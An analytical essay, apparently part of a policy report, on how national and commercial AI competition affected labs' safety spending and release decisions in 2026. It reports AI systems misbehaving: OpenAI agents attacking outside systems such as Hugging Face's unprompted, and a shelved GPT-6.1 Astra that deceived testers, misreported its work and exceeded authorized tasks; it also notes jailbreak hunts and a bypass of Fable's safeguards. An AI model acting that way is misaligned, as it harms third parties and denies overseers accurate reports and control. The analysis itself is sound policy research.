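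Catalini and colleagues don't think the market will ensure safety, though. They expect many companies to find it worthwhile to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, because checking is expensive and a company that skips it keeps the profits while others bear much of the risk. A company may earn back what it spends on precautions that customers can see, but guarding against a catastrophe that would hit everyone still looks like a net cost.

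A race between states may, however, encourage security against theft. A lab that spends money on keeping foreign spies away from its AI gives up some research, and so a little capability, but it protects its lead (Δ in the basic model). The more a government fears its rival, the more of this spending it will want, even if it would be happy for the same lab to do less safety testing. A formal model that uses a single number for safety cannot represent a lab that becomes more careful about theft and less careful about whether its AI is safe.

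## What national competition does to safety investment

A lab that stops to make its models safer has to consider who will catch up in the meantime. For a leading American lab, that is usually another American lab. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 passage in which Dario Amodei wrote that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

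Commercial competition therefore limits what one lab can do alone. A foreign rival matters more when the American labs consider slowing down together, or when their government considers requiring them to, because then no domestic competitor would gain. Either kind of competition can reduce safety investment, meaning the computing power, staff, money and time that labs spend on making models safe and secure instead of more capable.

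### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability to the precautions each would need. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's precautions in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

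OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a comparable rule, which requires the company to halt further development of AI with "Critical" capabilities until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. One such capability is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the new version, OpenAI also wrote that it might loosen its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards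 "at a level more protective".

The clause drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarized it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well" (Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Her summary omits all the conditions, which makes the clause sound looser than it is. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and the check on overall risk is easier to pass than it sounds, because a second dangerous system adds less to the total once one is already on the market. A lab could loosen its precautions and truthfully report that overall risk had changed little, and the next lab could then cite both systems to justify loosening its own.

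Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It aims to meet the industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting it too.

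People disagree about how big a change this was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically mentioned doing so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments.

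The defence is accurate about the text, but it makes the original promise look less valuable than most readers had assumed. Anthropic gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab stops and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

This reasoning applies to domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, and Anthropic's argument would still hold if every reckless lab were American. But a foreign rival makes the problem harder to solve. Congress could put every American lab under the same rule, so that none would fall behind another by obeying it, but it couldn't impose that rule on a lab in Beijing.

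### Whether a leader can afford to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz printed in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

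*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which later passed 1,300 signatures. Fist and Khan think the government should prepare in ways it would not regret if the danger proved exaggerated. They also warn that slower progress would delay new medicines and other benefits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown that September. He wrote that AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without being told to. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally with authoritarian ones. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak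 to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could now "greatly reduce the risk".

Amodei thought the United States could do this without giving up its lead, because a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of that lead for testing and alignment research (work on making models do what their developers intend) and still finish first. He also wanted to protect the lead with chip controls, better defences against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

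His own numbers make this difficult. If the lead is six to twelve months, using all of it would provide at best the lower end of the "year or two" he wants. The rest would have to come from slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it, and slowing China down may make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That response was likely because the proposal pairs a slowdown with limits on China's chips.

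Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a year or two would fall far short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume, using its lead to go as slowly as it could without losing.

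The American lead may matter more than its length in months suggests, because labs that rely on distillation need a better model to copy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks China is further from being able to push the frontier itself than Amodei allows, and that there are ways to manage the threat that it will. On that view, an American slowdown would partly slow China too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much Chinese labs could do alone, and nobody will know that until they have no better model to copy.

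Leaders rarely feel far enough ahead to slow down. In September, Trump claimed a longer lead than Amodei does but still refused to slow down. He evidently wanted to keep the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

One commenter on the LessWrong forum illustrated this reasoning with rough odds. Suppose a lab believes that things will go well 80% of the time if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% of the time if someone else does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake. But this is only an argument against stopping long enough for someone else to build it first. A lab with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still expect to be first. The lab can use the argument as an excuse for speed only when it is unsure how large its lead is, as it usually will be.

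### How much time the labs have bought

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic had stopped one training run while the rest of its research went on. Both descriptions could be right, because a company can lose customers through a delay that does little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

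Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for both waiting periods, along with results for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

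| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even so, a 60-day rule would gain far more time than the pretraining delay. If Chinese labs kept their present speed, a delay of about four months would be shorter than Amodei's estimate of the American lead but longer than the shortest estimates. If the shortest estimates are right, a government that feared China would have a serious reason to refuse.

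Outsiders cannot easily check that Anthropic has delayed pretraining as it says. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the company's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share-sale prospectus that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the blogger accepts that the schedule changed. A LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

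According to Rodriguez, OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests. So competition with China does not rule out every pause. But both pauses were much shorter than the American lead, and they provide little evidence about whether a lab would stop for six months.

### The government as customer

Governments can also influence safety through what they buy. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

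On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case went ahead. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

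Anthropic had kept its limits, and the Pentagon had found another supplier. But the break was incomplete, since the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos.

The dispute concerned how the military could use a model and did not directly change what Anthropic spent on making models safe. Even if the Pentagon had paid the contract's full $200 million in one year, that would have been only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue that spring. The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat, and other labs will have noticed that insisting on limits could get a company labeled. If they respond by setting fewer limits, their safety staff may lose influence over what the labs sell, even if safety budgets stay the same.

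Military buyers have some reason to pay for the parts of safety that make a model reliable and controllable, since a model that ignores instructions or leaks secrets is of little use to them. They have less reason to pay for a model's ability to refuse a harmful order from its owner.

The Pentagon is unlikely to have caused the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though the new version took effect on 24 February, three days before Trump's order. The person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.

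### Protection against theft

A government that is indifferent to alignment can still care a great deal about whether a rival steals a model, so rivalry should favour spending on security. Labs need government help with this. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, cites a RAND finding that strong protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will require assistance from the national security community.

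Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even top-tier states are unlikely to steal its models. That would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, but outside critics put AI companies at level two or three in 2025. Anthropic counts the threshold for dramatic speed-up as met if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include AI's help with research. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up puts the company close to that point or past it. Anthropic itself has committed only to ambitious security research projects, thorough logging of its AI development and similar steps.

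Under the recommended standard, a lab's security has to match the strongest attackers who are outside any credible safety agreement. If China joined such an agreement and kept to it, American labs could spend less on keeping out Chinese spies. Some of the new security spending therefore only offsets a danger that the rivalry made worse.

Anthropic's training delay is a test of whether security crowds out alignment research. In its October prospectus, Anthropic said the delay would let it strengthen its protection against theft. In the November essay, Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. A LessWrong commenter read the essay as saying that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment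 and safety. If so, security and alignment work both grew at the expense of capabilities. That is evidence against crowding out, but it comes from a single lab whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

Security can still get in the way of other safety work. Amodei's plan depends on outside evaluators having roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to give. Mowshowitz reports that in practice the labs have not given evaluators quite that much, partly to protect their intellectual property. A government worried about spies would want to restrict outsiders' access further.

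### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of AI hacking incidents, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies agreed to four layers of checks, most of which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in full. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies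 will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. It lets companies choose and pay their auditors, sets no qualifications for those auditors, and does not require anyone to publish the results. It also sets no minimum for safety spending and no limit on speed. The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether they are strict enough, so a lab with a small, well-run safety programme could pass.

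The promises may have more force than their voluntary form suggests. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public commitments. The signers also acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", and David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

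It is hard to say how much rivalry with China contributed to these light terms. Trump had already answered the call for a slowdown with his line about whoever wins AI, and on the day of the signing he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. But his administration had favoured light regulation since it took office, and probably would have without a foreign competitor. The rivalry gave the administration an argument that also appeals to people who like regulation.

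Amodei has since proposed much stronger rules. Frontier labs would have to assess risks before training, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. Lifland supports all of these. Mowshowitz worries that a company determined to evade the requirements could write a risk report that looked fine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's role. He agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, and doubts that the industry should police itself. His objection is a good reason to keep Amodei from writing the law alone, but a weaker argument against the proposals, most of which would let outsiders check Amodei's company.

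### Separating national from commercial rivalry

No public data separate the effect of national rivalry on safety investment from the effect of commercial rivalry. Both have intensified in the same labs, often in the same months. For instance, OpenAI introduced its rival-dependent clause about three months after DeepSeek released R1, which is consistent with Chinese competition making the company less willing to bind itself. But OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and others at the time.

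To do better, researchers would need comparable figures from several labs on safety staff and computing power over several years. They could then see whether labs cut back on safety more after a strong Chinese release than after an equally strong American one. Even that comparison would not show whether competition had kept governments from passing laws.

People in the industry mostly describe the pressure on individual labs as commercial. In his September essay, Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and treats China mainly as a limit on what anyone can do about it. Rodriguez likewise says labs are reluctant to slow down because they would lose customers, investors and researchers. These accounts fit the distinction at the start of this section, but they come from people with views to defend.

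Commercial competition can also improve safety, and national rivalry may do the most harm by weakening this effect. Amodei says he has told new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says other labs then become much more interested in the practice, and he sees a similar effect with customers. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the effect is plausible as long as people can choose between labs. It works badly between the United States and China, because officials discourage researchers from travelling and customers increasingly have to buy from their own side.

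AI companies can still fund safety during a national race. If Z.AI keeps its promise to spend billions of dollars on safety, that spending will have grown during the race, though perhaps more slowly than the danger.

### Whether a state project would be more careful

A state project could remove domestic competition, which limits labs most. If the government merged the American labs, no domestic rival could overtake a team that stopped to run more tests, and the project could in principle use its whole lead over China for testing. That might give it six to twelve months, compared with the few weeks the labs managed in 2026. In most of the formal models, having fewer racers is also safer if hostility stays the same.

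Intelligence agencies would also help protect the project from theft, and it would have no shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic, by contrast, warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

A government project would answer to politicians, though, and the Manhattan Project's needless risks late in the war suggest that governments can be impatient too. A government would most likely start an AI project because it feared China, and officials who had just told Congress that the country was in a race would find it awkward to spend a year on testing. The project might also lead China to start its own, which would make the Americans less sure of their lead and so less willing to use it for safety work.

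Military aims are another concern. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought it almost as likely as not that the military or intelligence agencies would control a successful project. Given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a project under Pentagon control seems unlikely to keep a private company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Secrecy seems the most serious objection. Much of the public evidence in this section exists because employees signed an open letter, companies published their policies and incidents, a company had to list risks in its prospectus, and Anthropic gave METR's researchers access. Staff on a classified project could do little of this without risking prosecution. A well-designed project would give outside evaluators security clearances, but the evaluators would report to officials who wanted the model finished.

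The case for a state project therefore depends heavily on why a government starts it. A project meant to slow the labs down could be considerably safer than the present arrangement. If the aim were to beat China, the project would probably guard its models better than any company does, but there is little reason to expect it to spend the time it gained on alignment.

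## What national competition does to release decisions

A lab that has finished a model must decide whether to keep it for its own staff, give it to the government first, offer it to selected customers, sell it to everyone, or publish the weights. Labs often move down this list over several months, and they can make different choices for different versions of one model. Rivalry between states gives labs reasons for and against every option.

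| Choice | Why rivalry favours it | Why rivalry counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house use only | The rival cannot copy or study the model, which can still speed up the lab's research | Customers abroad buy from the rival |
| Government first | Officials can repair their own systems, or attack the rival's | Customers wait while the rival's labs keep selling |
| Selected customers | Banks and power companies at home can fix weaknesses before the rival finds them | Excluded countries have a reason to turn to the rival |
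| General sale | Foreign businesses come to depend on the country's AI | The rival can misuse the model or train on its answers |
| Published weights | Developers everywhere build on the model | The rival gets it free and for good |

National competition gives labs reasons both to sell their models widely and to restrict them, because people disagree about what winning means. If it means a world that runs on American technology, as David Sacks put it, labs should sell their best models everywhere. If it means staying ahead of China in what AI can do, every sale to a foreign customer risks leaking those capabilities to China. A lab can partly satisfy both aims by selling a restricted version widely and the full version to a few customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, though they seem to have worried more about hackers than about China.

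### Mythos and Fable

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In-house use began on 24 February. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

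Fear of misuse best explains the restricted release. The skill that lets a company repair its software also lets a criminal break into it, and the restriction gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the decision. The company may instead have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Even in June, it included the public version in subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure it could meet demand. But a chip shortage would explain a waiting list or a high price better than it explains a rule limiting the model to defensive work. Neither explanation depends on competition with China, since a lab with no foreign rival would have faced the same criminals.

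Anthropic intended to release such models widely eventually. In its April announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, the company said it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, and would test them on a less risky model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected users Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this came less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough.

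Fable relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In a bounty programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method of using the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

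Commercial pressure probably explains the timing of Fable's release. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". As a result, biologists got the weaker model for most questions in their field until the company could build a narrower filter. A lab that mainly wanted to keep its models' abilities from China would have had little reason to hurry.

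### Early access for the government

Trump signed an executive order on early access a week before Fable came out. A law-firm note on Mondaq (2026) identifies new frontier models as the catalyst, for an administration that had consistently resisted anything that might slow AI down. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which has four main terms:

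- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability.
- A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count.
- A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government may choose together which partners get early access.

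All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its terms may not be read as authorising compulsory licences. Officials had until 1 August to design the details, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

The drafting of the order shows how rivalry limited it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". According to Transformer, Sacks had tried to stop the order, and the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff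 and the national cyber director revived it.

A lab can go on training its next model while officials test the last one, so a 90-day wait would mainly reduce its sales and the research those sales would have paid for. If American models are three to six months ahead, the wait wouldn't necessarily use up half or more of that lead. Trump's objection makes more sense if the lead he had in mind was in customers.

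Critics disagreed about where the order would lead. Transformer quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the order a mistake because it prepared the ground for a licensing system and kept the details secret. OpenAI said it would comply. In a policy blueprint published the same week, it went further than the order by supporting mandatory testing of the most capable models, but it opposed giving the testers power to block a release.

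### Eighteen days in June

Ball's worry soon looked reasonable. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a directive under export control law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned other AI companies that they might now need ways to check their users' nationality.

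The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (about 100, according to Engadget, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). Four days later, officials lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable.

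In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the episode as the first major use of American export controls against AI models themselves. Anthropic could not lawfully refuse, so for 18 days the government had a binding say in whom a frontier lab served. This was state direction, so the United States crossed the third threshold in June 2026. It then went back below it, unless officials would treat a breach of the agreement as grounds for restoring the controls.

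Safety and rivalry are hard to separate in this case. The fault was in the safeguards, and a criminal in the United States could have exploited it as easily as a foreign spy. Yet the directive distinguished people by nationality, and Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) links it to fears about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Officials may also have chosen export law because it was the quickest binding power they had, since the June order gave them none. They used national competition to justify both withdrawing the model and bringing it back within three weeks. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the ban, he said the government's work with Anthropic would strengthen American leadership in AI.

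The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was a good idea but he disliked "the government picking the customers". This was only a request, but by late June OpenAI could see from Anthropic's case that officials had a stronger tool.

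### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. On 3 September it had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features, much like the arrangement for Fable and Mythos. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI said it would not release it.

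OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

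OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release the model and to withhold it. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin. But a business that hands its accounts to an AI agent needs to know what the agent did, so a model that misreports its work is also a bad product. Mythos was different, because its paying users would have been delighted with it and the harm would have fallen on other people. OpenAI also still had something new to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

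OpenAI had legal reasons for caution too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused some model work just after Anthropic insisted that it had no need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares, which gave them a reason to release the new products investors want, but also to avoid scandals.

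Nobody involved cited China as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1, and nobody is reported to have cited it as a reason for releasing the model. A race between states would normally favour release, so rivalry with China was at most a weak pressure on OpenAI, which shelved the model anyway. The case shows that a lab can give up a launch while its government talks of winning the race, at least when the model is unreliable and the wait is short.

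### Why Chinese labs publish weights

Chinese labs have published their models more often than American ones, mostly for business reasons. The Cipher Brief's contributor writes that Alibaba published its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service, and that DeepSeek published its own to attract researchers. ByteDance competes for Chinese consumers with its Doubao chatbot, which more than 100 million of them use every day, and it keeps the underlying model closed. That is evidence against the idea that Beijing ordered its labs to give their models away to weaken America.

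The Chinese state still benefits from open models, because governments in poorer countries that want AI under their own control often build on Chinese ones, as do start-ups, including some American ones. A lab in second place also gives up little by releasing its models openly, because the leader already has something better. That reasoning would weaken if a Chinese lab took the lead, because its owners would then have a product worth protecting and officials might not want Americans to download it.

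American officials have wanted both influence and control. The Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models, partly because they could become standards abroad. The same month, OpenAI postponed an open model to run more safety tests. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), Altman stressed that a company cannot take weights back once it has released them. OpenAI released two open models that August, but American labs have kept their most capable models closed.

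If those models were open, officials would lose the power they used in the June directive. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, customers could have kept running their own copies. This gives foreign customers a reason to prefer open models. A hospital in Brazil that relied on Fable lost it overnight because of a letter from the US government, whereas one running a downloaded Qwen model could have carried on. The commercial case for Chinese open-weight models grows stronger each time the United States cuts off access.

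### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a company keeps its model closed, rivals can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to use distillation to train competing models in "authoritarian countries", and it fears the copies would lack safeguards.

This is one reason a Fable user may get an answer from Opus 4.8. The filter applies to everyone, so it also protects Anthropic from American competitors, and the company would have a commercial motive for it even if China had no AI labs. Its effect on ordinary customers depends on how often it wrongly flags their work as copying, and Anthropic has published no separate figure for that. The protection is partial, because a rival whose requests trigger the filter can still learn from the answers of Opus 4.8, which is also a strong model.

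Tighter restrictions make a model harder to copy but reduce the lab's revenue. If a lab sells only to customers it has vetted, a Chinese competitor must get access through one of them or steal the model. Keeping the model in-house prevents distillation altogether, but the lab then earns nothing from selling access. A national race strengthens the case for these restrictions because the government, as well as the lab, then cares about copying. But they may not delay competitors much. Z.AI had matched Mythos at finding security flaws by August, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos from the start and Fable's filters covered hacking. Either some of the ability leaked anyway, or Z.AI developed it largely by itself.

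### If every lab published everything

Gan's model of three racing labs gives a reason to want less secrecy. If each lab immediately published every finding about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three, so a lab deciding whether to speed up would have to count all the danger its extra research added, instead of a third of it.

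Under these conditions, the labs slow to the pace that Gan's common rule would set, without anyone imposing the rule. If they kept their findings secret but speed no longer affected who won the prize, they would put 0.33% of their computing power into research instead of 0.06%.

Today's open-weight releases fall far short of this. A lab usually publishes a model months after training it and keeps much of its method private. Gan accepts that delays and private research would bring back part of the incentive to race. His third caveat is that the model doesn't account for published findings also reaching foreign rivals. If only American labs published, Chinese labs could combine American findings with their own secrets and pull ahead. The American government would be unlikely to allow that in a race, and publishing only to American labs would require a way to keep the findings from foreigners.

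If Chinese labs also published everything, foreign access would stop being a problem, because the shared frontier would include more labs. Each government would then have to trust that the other's labs were publishing everything, which is about as hard as verifying a treaty. Gan's model also covers only loss of control of AI, not criminal use. Publishing a model like Mythos immediately would have helped attackers before anyone had repaired the software.

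### Models that outsiders cannot see

Fear of misuse, copying and foreign access gives labs reasons to keep their best models in-house for longer. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and for 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. Transformer quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who calls the 30-day review a "reasonable compromise" but thinks that what the government learns about models used inside the labs matters more.

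The order does little about this, because its 30-day period is counted back from a model's release. If the order had applied to Mythos and Anthropic had given officials the full 30 days before 7 April, they would have received the model on 8 March, after 12 days of in-house use. The period would never start for a model that a lab didn't plan to release, although the lab could still ask for an assessment.

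Unreleased models can also do harm. Fortune (2026) reports that one played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has never publicly named the model and has since deactivated it. Outside researchers could not have tested it or warned anyone about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of a race with hidden capabilities, a model produces profit and danger only once a lab deploys it. The attack shows that the danger can come before deployment. The benefit can too, since a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Both make a long hidden period worse than their version suggests.

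Labs can withhold a model from general sale without hiding it. Anthropic published a long account of its tests of Mythos Preview, including some troubling things that early versions had done, and let outside groups and government bodies examine the model. It was Anthropic's first such account for a model it was not putting on general sale. But outsiders get this information and access only if the lab chooses to provide them. Jain's remark that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users leaves open how high the bar is for models that only its staff use.

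Like outside testers, rival governments don't know how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, and they have more reason to assume the worst. Suppose public models put the United States four months ahead. If officials in Beijing think American labs hold their models back for one to six months, the real lead could be five to ten months. A cautious official would plan for ten and press Chinese labs to move faster than the true gap required.

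Disclosing what a model can do can also provoke a rival, as the Chinese reaction to Mythos showed. Publishing test results while withholding the model, as Anthropic did, may alarm the Chinese government almost as much as a release would. Publishing them would calm the race only if Chinese officials would otherwise have imagined a more powerful model.
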